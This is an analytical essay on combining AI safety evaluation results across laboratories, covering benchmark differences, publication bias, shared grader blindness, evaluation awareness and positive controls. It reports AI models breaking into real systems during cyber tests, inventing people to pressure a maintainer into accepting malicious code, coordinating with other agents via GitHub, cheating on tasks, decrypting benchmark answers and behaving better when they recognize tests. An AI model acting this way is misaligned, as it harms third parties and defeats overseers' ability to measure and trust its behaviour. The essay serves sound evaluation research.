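Tests that people cite for the same purpose can still define failure differently. AdvBench and XSTest, for example, are public prompt sets used as evidence that a model is safe to release. AdvBench has 520 harmful requests, and a model fails by answering them. But as Kaur points out, XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless, and a model fails by refusing them. A model that passed both would have 770 clean trials, but only 520 would be evidence about harmful answers. Scoring rules can also differ, as when one laboratory uses a stricter judge than another.

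Trial units vary even within one organization's results. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a public record of the company's tests on many developers' models. For chemical and biological weapons, it gives the chance that an attack succeeds in one attempt. For agents that cheat on their tasks, it gives the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. In red-teaming, the choice of unit can greatly change the upper bound on the success rate. Kaur counts 100 messages from one expert, each adapted to the model's last reply, as one trial because the messages are not independent. Ten such campaigns without a success give an upper bound of 26 percent per campaign. A laboratory that counted each message as a trial would report 1,000 trials without a success and an upper bound of 0.30 percent per message.

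Kaur compared AdvBench, HarmBench (another widely used set of harmful requests) and 9,089 real user queries. By two standard measures of distance between collections of text, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the user queries. Clean results on the two benchmarks therefore apply to different populations of requests.

Skilled attackers also find failures that plain requests miss. In one of Kaur's invented examples, an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 on a fixed benchmark, but nine out of ten expert campaigns against it succeed. Safeguards reduce the number of failures a test finds. Many companies run classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and replies, alongside their models. A test measures the whole product if the classifiers are on and only the model if they are off.

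Even when all six conditions match, the models may differ. In a red-teaming competition that Gray Swan held in November 2026, attackers succeeded in 0.3 percent of attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4 percent against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Pooling the attempts would give an average that depends on how often people attacked each model, and it would be a poor estimate of the success rate against either of these two.

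### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched the records of its own cybersecurity evaluations, including 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, spanning six of those runs, in which a model gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems.

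All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional network and retrieve hidden data. Four of the runs made up one incident, in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software is installed from, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model caused the third incident.

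On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported an incident of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a capture-the-flag exercise with seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

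| Results | Events | Runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, counting incidents | 3 | 141,006 | 0.0021% |
| Anthropic, counting runs | 6 | 141,006 | 0.0043% |
| AISI, Mythos 5 runs | 9 | 43 | 20.9% |
| Anthropic and AISI runs added together | 15 | 141,049 | 0.0106% |

The pooled rate is 2.5 times Anthropic's rate and about one two-thousandth of AISI's. If it applied to both settings, we would expect about 0.005 events in AISI's 43 runs and about 15 in Anthropic's 141,006. The one-sided upper bound on the pooled rate is 0.016 percent. That bound is valid for the average over these 141,049 runs, but Anthropic ran 99.97 percent of them, so the average hardly reflects AISI's setting. Giving the two organizations equal weight would produce a rate of 10.5 percent, which describes neither setting any better.

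### How the two sets of tests differed

| | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Unauthorized access to a real organization's systems | Unsanctioned action against real people or organizations, successful or not |
| Models | Several Claude models | Mythos 5 |
| Internet access | Open by mistake, with prompts stating there was none | Open deliberately |
| Runs counted | All runs in which Claude could have reached the internet | Runs of one exercise |
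| How investigators found events | Search by AI agents through old transcripts | Automated scan and expert review |
| Cyber safeguards | Off in the runs with incidents | Off |

AISI's and Anthropic's evaluations are most alike in their safeguards, but they define an event differently enough to change the counts. The most serious attempts in AISI's evaluation failed, so some of its nine runs might not qualify under Anthropic's definition. Anthropic's count might have exceeded six if its runs had been searched for failed attempts.

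The tasks also put different pressures on the models. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models toward rule-breaking solutions, though some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. Anthropic's models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, so a model that reached a real system had some reason to think the system was part of the exercise. Anthropic later concluded that Mythos 5 had disregarded strong evidence to the contrary.

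Anthropic's denominator is also uncertain. The 141,006 runs do not include a fourth incident, the Opus 4.6 break-in that Anthropic's first search missed. Adding that incident's single run to the numerator alone would bring the total to seven and the rate to 0.0050 percent, or about one in 20,000, which is too high. Dividing by the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's wider search would give one in 69 million, but that collection included training environments and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and dividing by that number gives one in 1.3 million. The highest and lowest of these rates differ by a factor of about 3,400, depending on which transcripts count as opportunities for a break-in.

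AISI's denominator is clearer, but its runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. For nine events in 43 independent runs, the exact two-sided interval would be 10 to 36 percent, so the true uncertainty must be greater than that. AISI also investigated this exercise because its security team had noticed suspicious traffic coming from it, so the rate is probably higher than the rate across all of AISI's exercises.

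Anthropic also simulated the setting of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of the simulated runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 percent. In AISI's exercise, the rate for Mythos 5 was 21 percent. Mythos 5 caused only one of the known incidents in Anthropic's original evaluations, but nobody can calculate its rate there without knowing how many of the 141,006 runs used it. The differences among these results are too large to treat as random variation around a single rate for Mythos 5.

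### Comparing models under the same conditions

The other models in AISI's exercise provide a better comparison because they faced the same challenge and investigators applied the same definition. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned action in one of 35 runs, or 2.9 percent. The remaining five models did so in none of their 44 combined runs. If all the runs were independent and Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same rate, Mythos 5 would account for nine or more of their ten events less than 2 percent of the time. The shared files weaken this evidence, but the two models still appear to differ. Pooling all 122 runs gives a rate of 8.2 percent, which hides the differences between models.

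AISI has since used simulations to compare models more systematically. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), it gave OpenAI models cybersecurity tasks in which other language models simulated the whole environment, so no attack could reach a real person. With its cyber classifiers off, GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. This comparison is easier to interpret than one between AISI's runs and Anthropic's, though rates in a simulation may differ from those on a live network.

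Counts that can't be added may still be useful warnings. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the AISI exercise. Mythos 5 often attacked people after giving invalid reasons for thinking they were simulated. Models from other providers behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. A developer whose model has a clean record should therefore treat another developer's incident as a reason to test for the same failure.

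### Common factors in model behavior

If models from different laboratories tend to fail for the same underlying reasons, an analyst might use results on one test to learn about another without adding their counts. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, offers a way to do this. They assume that each test-taker has a hidden trait, such as mathematical ability, and that each question has a difficulty and a sensitivity to that trait. In a simple version for safety tests,

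log odds of failure = a(b − θ)

Here θ is the strength of the model's safety trait, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's sensitivity to the trait. Analysts estimate all three from the results of many models on many items.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted models of this kind to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the variance between the language models: refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. For several benchmarks, about ten items chosen to suit the model under test were enough to estimate its full score, at 1 to 3 percent of the usual cost.

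This supports combining evidence across benchmarks, but it also implies that the benchmarks contain less evidence than their size suggests. If ten items are enough to estimate a score, the remaining hundreds add little information about the trait behind it. An analyst who pooled eight such benchmarks and counted every item as independent evidence about that trait would greatly overstate how much evidence there was.

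Researchers at OpenAI found shared structure in more natural conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older ChatGPT models from 2023 and 2024. Five recent OpenAI models wrote new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations. The researchers graded the replies for 19 kinds of misbehavior and compared the results with rates in production. In 95 percent of cases, the prediction was within a factor of 11 of the production rate. That margin is wide, but the rates spanned four orders of magnitude and the conversations were two to three years old.

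Prediction errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to agentic work than in the others. These six include lying about tools and misrepresenting work as complete. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools, so they give a model few opportunities for these failures. They would also give it few opportunities for break-ins like those in the cybersecurity tests, which took between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work in Anthropic's incidents.

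Sheahan and Carroll then compared 15 models from four laboratories on their replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. They asked GPT-5.4 to flag any reply it considered misaligned. For 11 of the models, they could compare their ranking with published scores from Petri, a tool that simulates high-stakes situations to provoke deception, sabotage of oversight and other serious misbehavior. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order. As an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 may have favored other OpenAI models. A second judge produced almost the same ranking, but it was OpenAI's o3, so the check doesn't remove the concern.

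### Whether common failures predict rare ones

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for why the WildChat ranking agrees with Petri's. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general safety trait that also governs behavior when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall scores may depend largely on ordinary failures, such as made-up facts and poorly judged refusals, in which case both rankings measure the same everyday quality. They don't know which explanation is right, and the WildChat ranking can't settle it, because a behavior that occurs in fewer than 3 in 10,000 replies could easily be absent from all 10,000 replies by a given model.

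Even if a general trait exists, we could infer little from it about the rate of a rare behavior, because in item response theory that rate also depends on how sensitive the behavior is to the trait. Suppose one model fails a common item 10 percent of the time and another fails it 5 percent of the time, so the odds of failure differ by a factor of 2.1. If a catastrophic behavior is equally sensitive to the trait, the first model's odds of it are also 2.1 times as high. If the behavior is twice as sensitive, the factor is 4.5, and if it is unrelated to the trait, the two models' odds are equal. Nobody can estimate that sensitivity until some models have shown the behavior.

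The absolute rate is even harder to estimate, because it depends on b. When no model has ever failed an item, the fit keeps improving as b falls toward minus infinity, so b has no finite estimate, just as the log odds of a pool of zeros have none. A shared factor might therefore help rank models by risk, but it can't provide an upper bound for a behavior that nobody has observed.

The Mythos 5 incidents suggest that narrower measures are more useful. Anthropic did not foresee misalignment this severe from its pre-release audits. But Mythos 5 did unusually badly, compared with Anthropic's other models, on tests of the specific habits behind the incidents, such as interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing the task. This is some evidence that a milder failure can be a sign of a catastrophic one when both come from the same habit. However, Anthropic chose those tests knowing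 what had gone wrong, and picking the right mild failure in advance is much harder.

### Results that never reach the pool

Even comparable results can mislead an analyst who sees only some of them. Medical researchers call it *publication bias* when studies with statistically significant results are more likely to be published than others. In AI safety, the bias could run in either direction, because a developer may prefer to publish tests that found no failures, while an outside researcher may prefer to publish a striking failure.

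In the most extreme case, laboratories publish only evaluations with no events, so the published pool contains no events whatever the true rate is. If the true rate were 1 percent, about 8 percent of evaluations with 250 trials would have no events, so laboratories that ran about 500 evaluations could publish forty of them. An analyst who pooled those forty would report an upper bound of 0.03 percent, about one thirty-third of the true rate.

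An analyst who knows how many evaluations are missing can still calculate a bound by assuming that each had at least one failure. If ten are missing, this assumption gives ten failed evaluations out of fifty, and the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the chance that an evaluation has at least one failure is 31.6 percent. With 250 independent trials per evaluation, this corresponds to a failure rate of 0.15 percent per trial.

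| Clean evaluations published | Evaluations missing | Share published | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 100% | 0.030% |
| 40 | 1 | 98% | 0.047% |
| 40 | 5 | 89% | 0.099% |
| 40 | 10 | 80% | 0.15% |
| 40 | 40 | 50% | 0.36% |

These figures assume the same rate in every evaluation, so differences in rate would raise the bounds further. If any number of evaluations could be missing, the upper bound is 100 percent.

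### The Copas–Heckman method

Medical statisticians usually don't know how many studies are missing, so they test how sensitive their results are to different assumptions. The Copas–Heckman method is a well-known way to do this. The older version assumes that study results are normally distributed, which works badly when counts are close to zero. In *Copas-Heckman-type sensitivity analysis for publication bias in rare-event meta-analysis*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to rare events by replacing that assumption with a model of the counts themselves.

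They give each study a hidden score:

Z = a₀ + a₁√n + δ

A study with n patients is published if Z = a₀ + a₁√n + δ is above zero, where δ is random with a standard normal distribution. The chance of publication is therefore Φ(a₀ + a₁√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a₁ is positive, larger studies are more likely to be published. Bias arises if δ is correlated with the study's true effect, because published studies then differ systematically from unpublished ones. The method adjusts the fit for this difference.

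Published studies may not contain enough information to estimate all of these quantities. Analysts therefore assume one chance of publication for the smallest study and another for the largest, and solve for a₀ and a₁. Suppose they assume 50 percent for an AI evaluation with 100 trials and 99 percent for one with 10,000. Then a₁ is (2.326 − 0)/(100 − 10), or 0.0258, and a₀ is −0.258. An evaluation with 250 trials then has a 56 percent chance of publication, so about 0.8 evaluations of that size go unpublished for every one published. The analysts then refit the model under other assumptions to see how much the pooled result changes.

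Zhou and colleagues applied the method to 18 studies of whether treated catheters reduce bloodstream infections. Without adjusting for missing studies, they found an odds ratio of 0.26 (interval 0.13 to 0.51). They then kept the largest study's chance of publication at 99 percent and lowered the smallest study's from 90 percent to 10 percent. The estimate changed little and the benefit remained significant, so selective publication of this kind is unlikely to explain the result.

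The method can also handle single proportions, but it fails for forty clean evaluations of equal size because the formula for a₁ divides by the difference between the square roots of the largest and smallest sample sizes, which here is zero. The analyst can assume that all forty had the same chance of publication. The method then implies that ten evaluations are missing if that chance is 80 percent and forty if it is 50 percent, as in the last two rows of the table. But with no events to fit, the adjusted model still has no finite estimate of the rate, so the analyst has to count the missing evaluations and assume the worst about them.

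The Copas–Heckman method also assumes that publication depends on a study's size and its true effect, but a company that withholds a test because it went badly is reacting to the observed result. Other results are missing because nobody ran the test. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported in September that Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Anthropic's own simulations covered that model, but they can't replace a test by an outside body that chooses its own tasks and decides what counts as an event.

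### Gaps in published results

Laboratories often publish a result without the information an analyst would need to pool it. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about leading AI models, Kaur found only one measure for which the developer gave the exact numbers of both harmful results and trials. None of the nine disclosures described how trials depended on one another, so an analyst couldn't estimate ρ or correct for clustering.

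Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, the earlier example of clustered responses, also shows why both numbers have to use the same unit. Four of the 328 prompts were flagged, which gives a usable rate per prompt of 1.2 percent, with an exact two-sided interval from 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But users receive responses, and Anthropic did not state how many of the 1,640 responses (five per prompt) were harmful. If each flagged prompt produced between one and five harmful responses, the total is between 4 and 20, and the rate per response is between 0.24 and 1.2 percent. An analyst who wanted to combine this result with one from a developer that counted responses would have to guess a rate in that range.

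Kaur proposes that laboratories register their harm categories, sampling plans and decision rules before testing a model. A public record of planned evaluations would also let outsiders count those that were never published. Medical statisticians already use counts of unpublished trials from clinical trial registries to inform Copas-type models.

Another approach is to have one organization examine several companies directly. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its first Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, including how they use the models internally. METR studied the models' capabilities and alignment and how well the companies monitored them. METR judged it plausible that agents working inside these companies could set up a small "rogue deployment", operating on their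 own without anyone knowing, and that they had a motive to do so.

An evaluator with this kind of access can apply one definition to all four companies and ask each for the failed tests and denominators that public documents leave out. But METR's conclusion is a judgment about what was plausible across the companies, based on several kinds of evidence. It doesn't include a rate per trial, so an analyst could not add it to a pool of counts or use it to lower an upper bound.

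## What if every evaluation misses the behavior for the same reason?

Suppose the forty clean evaluations use the same definitions and trial units, and the laboratories published every result. The pooled result can still be misleading if a single fault keeps all forty from recording the behavior. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) trace some hidden risks to blind spots in the assessment methods and say that these risks often surface only in deployment. Adding trials makes it less likely that evaluators missed the behavior by chance, but it doesn't correct a fault that every trial shares.

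### Independent and shared misses

The rate has so far counted only recorded events. Let p now be the underlying rate, including failures that nobody records. *Detection sensitivity*, written s, is the probability that an evaluation records the behavior given that the model is disposed to it. For single trials, it is the chance that evaluators record a failure that the model is disposed to. If misses are independent, each trial produces an event with probability ps, and the bound follows as before:

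(1 − ps)^n = 0.05

p ≈ 3/(n·s)

With 10,000 clean trials, a sensitivity of 0.7 raises the upper bound from 0.03 to 0.043 percent, and a sensitivity of 0.1 raises it to 0.3 percent. Evaluators can make up for independent misses by running more trials. If sensitivity halves, they need twice as many.

Now suppose the misses come all together. Let b be the probability that every test is blind to the behavior, and assume that otherwise the tests record every failure. The chance of a clean pool is then

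b + (1 − b)(1 − p)^n

If b is the probability that every evaluation misses the behavior for the same reason, the probability of seeing no failures is at least b, however many trials are pooled. When b is more than 5 percent, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 100 percent, even if every trial is clean. When b is 4 percent, 10,000 clean trials still give an upper bound of 0.046 percent.

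An evaluator with a prior can estimate how likely a model with a clean record is to be dangerous. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and a 30 percent chance that none of the tests can detect the danger if it is. Out of 1,000 such models, 900 are safe and 100 are dangerous, and the tests can't catch 30 of the dangerous ones. With enough trials, the other 70 will fail. That leaves 930 models with clean records, of which 30, or 3.2 percent, are dangerous. In general, if π is the prior probability that a model is dangerous and b is the probability that no test can detect the danger if it is, this share is πb/(πb + 1 − π).

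The table shows how the probability approaches that limit if a dangerous model misbehaves in one trial in 1,000 and a safe model never does. In the middle column, evaluators have an independent 30 percent chance of missing each failure. In the last column, there is a 30 percent chance that they miss every failure.

| Clean trials | Chance the model is dangerous, independent misses | Chance the model is dangerous, shared blindness |
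|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 250 | 8.5% | 8.6% |
| 1,000 | 5.2% | 5.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.010% | 3.2% |
| 100,000 | Effectively 0 | 3.2% |

In one evaluation of 250 trials, it makes almost no difference whether the misses are independent or share a cause. In a pool of 10,000 trials, however, the chance that the model is dangerous is about 300 times higher if the misses share a cause than if they are independent.

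The clean trials provide no estimate of b or of the correlation within an evaluation, so the 30 percent is a judgment. The limit would be 1.1 percent if b were 10 percent, and 5.3 percent if b were 50 percent. Adding a different kind of test lowers the limit more than running further trials of the same kind. If a second method has its own independent 30 percent chance of being blind, the chance that both are blind is 9 percent, and the limit falls to 1.0 percent. But if the second method is blind in 80 percent of the cases where the first one is, the limit falls only to 2.6 percent.

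### When the test lacks the trigger

A model may misbehave only in a context that none of the tests include. Let A be a set of situations that make up a share a of deployment but never occur in the test. Two steps show that a clean test can't bound the deployment rate below a:

1. Compare a model that never fails with one that fails in every situation in A and nowhere else. Both will pass any number of test trials.
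2. The first model's failure rate in deployment is zero and the second's is a, so a clean test is compatible with both rates.

If the test and deployment have no situations in common, a is 100 percent and the test gives no bound at all.

To get a bound for deployment, evaluators need an assumption that links the test distribution to the deployment distribution. Suppose no situation is more than w times as common in deployment as in the test, and the model always behaves the same way in the same situation. Then the deployment rate is at most w times the test rate. With w = 10, a test bound of 0.03 percent becomes a deployment bound of 0.3 percent. If another 1 percent of deployment consists of situations that the test never includes, the bound rises to 1.3 percent, and running more test trials cannot bring it below 1 percent.

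Short evaluations are likely to all miss behaviors that appear only during long tasks. OpenAI paused its long-running model after failures, and says the model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. A test that ends after ten minutes can't show what a model does after ten hours of obstacles. OpenAI now recommends that evaluations match the distribution and length of real runs. It also reports that improvements on the evaluations it built from these incidents led to safer behavior in production, which is some evidence that performance on those tests is linked to behavior in deployment.

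Replaying real conversations only narrows the gap. Williams and colleagues point out that a new model may have abilities that old conversations give it no chance to use. In their comparison, predictions from recent ChatGPT traffic were off by an average factor of 1.75, while those from WildChat's older public conversations were off by 2.44. These factors come from behaviors common enough to count, so they can't be used as w for a behavior nobody has seen.

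### Shared graders and weak elicitation

Forty evaluations with different prompts may still use the same grader, often another language model. If that grader can't recognize a particular failure, s is zero for that failure in all forty. People can also miss a failure because they don't look where it occurred, as when Anthropic's first scan for break-ins missed a set of transcripts.

Checking forecasts against production doesn't necessarily expose failures that a grader can't recognize. Williams and colleagues graded simulated and real conversations the same way, so such failures would be missing from both sets of results, and the forecast would look accurate. They had validated their graders earlier, but note that detecting deceptive behavior often depends on whether a model's written reasoning reveals its intent. Future models may reason less legibly or leave out important steps. When the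 researchers hid the reasoning from the grader in the WildChat test, the average error for misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

Human reviewers can have the same gap. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes reading runs in which an automated grader had flagged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating. At first the flags looked like errors, because the model's explanations of its solutions seemed honest. On closer reading, the explanations gave numbers that differed from those in the code. A reviewer who overruled the grader after the first reading would have recorded real events as clean trials.

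Weak elicitation matters most when the question is what a model *can* do. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this by placing dangers on a scale of severity. A model has a true level y_t, and testers report the highest level at which a test succeeds, so the result is a lower bound on the model's capability. The function r(y) describes how sensitive the tests are at each level. The chance that testers notice that a model has passed a threshold y* is

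1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from y* to y_t

Suppose the threshold is 6, the AI's true level is 8, and r is 0.5 throughout that range. The integral is 1, so the chance of detection is 63 percent. If testers can't draw out anything more dangerous than level 6, r is zero between 6 and 8, so the chance of detection is also zero, no matter how many tests they run at lower levels. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that these sensitivities will usually be hard to estimate accurately. Their model also assumes that dangers fall on a single scale, though an AI could be weak at one dangerous task and strong at another.

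### How often models recognize a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. This is a case of the trigger problem, because the signs of a test are part of the situation. It could also affect every evaluation in a pool, even if they cover different subjects.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 across real ChatGPT traffic, simulated deployment and six groups of traditional tests covering alignment, coding, mathematics and question answering. They used three measures. In the first, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each finished conversation and judged whether it was a test. In the second, a monitor searched the model's reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment evaluation. In the third, another monitor looked for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about the oversight process.

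| Measure | Traditional tests | Simulated deployment | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 98.9–100% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Mentions an alignment evaluation | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | Within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic | 0.12% |

The first row shows that the tests are recognizable, but not that the model recognized them while it was working. The separate copy relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. OpenAI says that many of its traditional evaluations draw on production traffic and don't have this problem.

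Suppose a model misbehaves only in conversations that the separate copy would judge to be real. If 98.9 percent of 10,000 traditional trials look like tests, only 110 trials could reveal the behavior, and the upper bound on its rate in realistic conversations is 2.7 percent. If all 10,000 look like tests, there is no bound. With simulated deployment, 9,490 of 10,000 trials could reveal the behavior, and the upper bound is 0.032 percent.

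Simulation is harder for agents because their tools' responses depend on files and websites that keep changing. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees. Another model then saw a real and a simulated ending to each run and tried to pick the real one. With basic imitation, it picked the simulated ending 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, when the imitating model could consult the original run, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

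Evaluation awareness persists in newer models. In its December 2026 account of how it measures alignment, OpenAI discusses it alongside external validity, meaning whether results from its fixed evaluations hold elsewhere. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures for Anthropic's models from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic judged that awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's automated audit transcripts. The figure was 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behavior, which a reader would need to correct a bound.

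How often models mention being tested is a poor guide to how often they recognize a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's tests of two Claude models. When testers asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5 percent of the time, up from 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test unprompted in only 2.3 percent of runs, down from 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5. An evaluator who looked only at unprompted mentions would have thought evaluation awareness was falling.

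Pooling results from several laboratories doesn't avoid this problem either. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which come from two different Chinese developers.

### Whether recognition changes behavior

A model's ability to recognize tests weakens a safety bound only if it makes the model behave better in tests than elsewhere. Some experiments have found that it does. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, used a training method that cut covert misbehavior in models such as o3 from about 13 percent to 0.4 percent. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the models often recognized the tests, and the researchers showed that this recognition lowered the rate of misbehavior.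 Part of the improvement may therefore have been limited to tests.

Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity directly, which is called steering. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 against internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. Steering might cause such changes simply by disrupting the model, so experiments need controls. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared steering open models along an awareness direction with steering them along random ones, and the random directions reproduced none of the effects.

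In a test by peralice, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs on a "honeypot", a task designed to tempt it to cheat. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the model cheated in 7 percent of runs. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days on one task and calls it very tentative.

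If the effect on Fable 5.2 applied to a whole pool, sensitivity would be 7/34, or 0.21, and a bound of 0.03 percent would rise to 0.15 percent. The model may have suspected a test even without the added line, in which case the true effect is larger. If a rarer behavior stopped entirely when the model recognized a test, no correction factor would be enough.

Other experiments have found little or no effect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who inserted statements about testing into the reasoning of open-weight models. They also compared answers in which the models made such statements on their own with answers in which they didn't. They found that the statements had only a limited effect on benchmark behavior. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling OpenAI's agents they were in an evaluation did not significantly change their performance.

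The agents' beliefs about the *purpose* of the test did matter. When Hsu and Arnesen stated the correct objective or an incorrect one, success rates moved substantially, in opposite directions. The models that most often voiced incorrect objectives also had the largest gaps between evaluation and production. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) similarly finds that different beliefs about a test have different consequences, and that a model is more likely to comply with a request it treats as a test of capabilities. Believing that a situation is a test can even make behavior worse, as when Mythos 5 attacked people it had wrongly concluded were simulated.

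These results are easier to reconcile if awareness has no single effect. A model that thinks it is in a safety test may become more careful, while one that thinks it is in a hacking exercise may become reckless. The null results are also narrow. Knecht and colleagues changed what models wrote about being tested, but not any recognition the models left unwritten. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites other researchers who trained models on invented documents about how evaluations work. Those models then scored as safer on benchmarks without ever mentioning a test. The contrast between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 also suggests that a null result for one version may not hold for the next.

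A model that recognizes a test can also invalidate the result. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases where the model worked out which web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. A score obtained that way does not measure search ability, however many questions the benchmark contains.

### Positive controls

A chemist who finds no lead in a water sample can check the method by running it on a sample known to contain lead. This check is called a positive control. In AI safety, evaluators can run the same test on a model known to have the dangerous behavior and count how often the test detects it. Researchers call a model trained to have such a behavior a *model organism*.

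The count gives an uncertain estimate of s. Suppose a control model misbehaves in 20 trials and the graders catch all 20. The one-sided 95 percent lower limit on their sensitivity is 0.05^(1/20), or 86 percent. To combine this with 10,000 clean trials of the new model while keeping 95 percent confidence overall, an evaluator can allow a 2.5 percent chance of error in each step. The lower limit on sensitivity then falls to 83 percent, and the upper bound on the new model's rate of misbehavior is 0.044 percent.

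A single success, such as OpenAI's retrospective check, shows much less. OpenAI's audit would have caught calculator hacking, but that is one detection in one attempt. If we treat each new type of misbehavior as a trial, the lower limit on the chance of catching another is only 5 percent. In another case, OpenAI's long-running model was an unplanned positive control, and the existing evaluations missed its failures.

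Donnelly and colleagues built a positive control for methods of detecting unspoken evaluation awareness. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § to their answers when they think they are being tested. They then trained the model further, teaching it to keep the symbol in its answers but stop discussing tests in its reasoning. Researchers who knew what the symbol meant could then tell, in individual cases, when the model had recognized a test.

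Donnelly and colleagues tried three families of methods for detecting from the model's internal activity that it recognized a test, including ten linear probes, which look for a pattern associated with a concept. None was reliably better than chance at predicting when the symbol would appear. They consider this an easy setting because the model relied on conspicuous signs of a test. So if a developer used one of these methods and found no unspoken awareness, that would be weak evidence that there was none.

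The control worked much better on some tests than on others. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, the trained model added the symbol in 99.7 percent of cases. On HarmBench's harmful requests, it did so in 5.0 percent of cases, rising to 94.3 percent when its instructions told it that the interaction was an evaluation. In a set of agentic misalignment scenarios, it added the symbol in only 0.4 percent of cases even when told this, although the original model had mentioned an evaluation in its reasoning in 13.5 percent. Sensitivity measured with this model on exam questions would therefore be weak evidence of sensitivity in tests of agents.

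Sensitivity measured on a control model trained to misbehave applies best to a model that shows the same behavior, in the same test, just as visibly. The measurement is good evidence that the logging works and that the graders recognize the failure. It may not apply to a model that is better at recognizing tests or that misbehaves more subtly than the control. If the evaluators planted a trigger in both the control model and the test prompts, the measurement also doesn't show that the prompts contain whatever triggers the behavior in an ordinary model.

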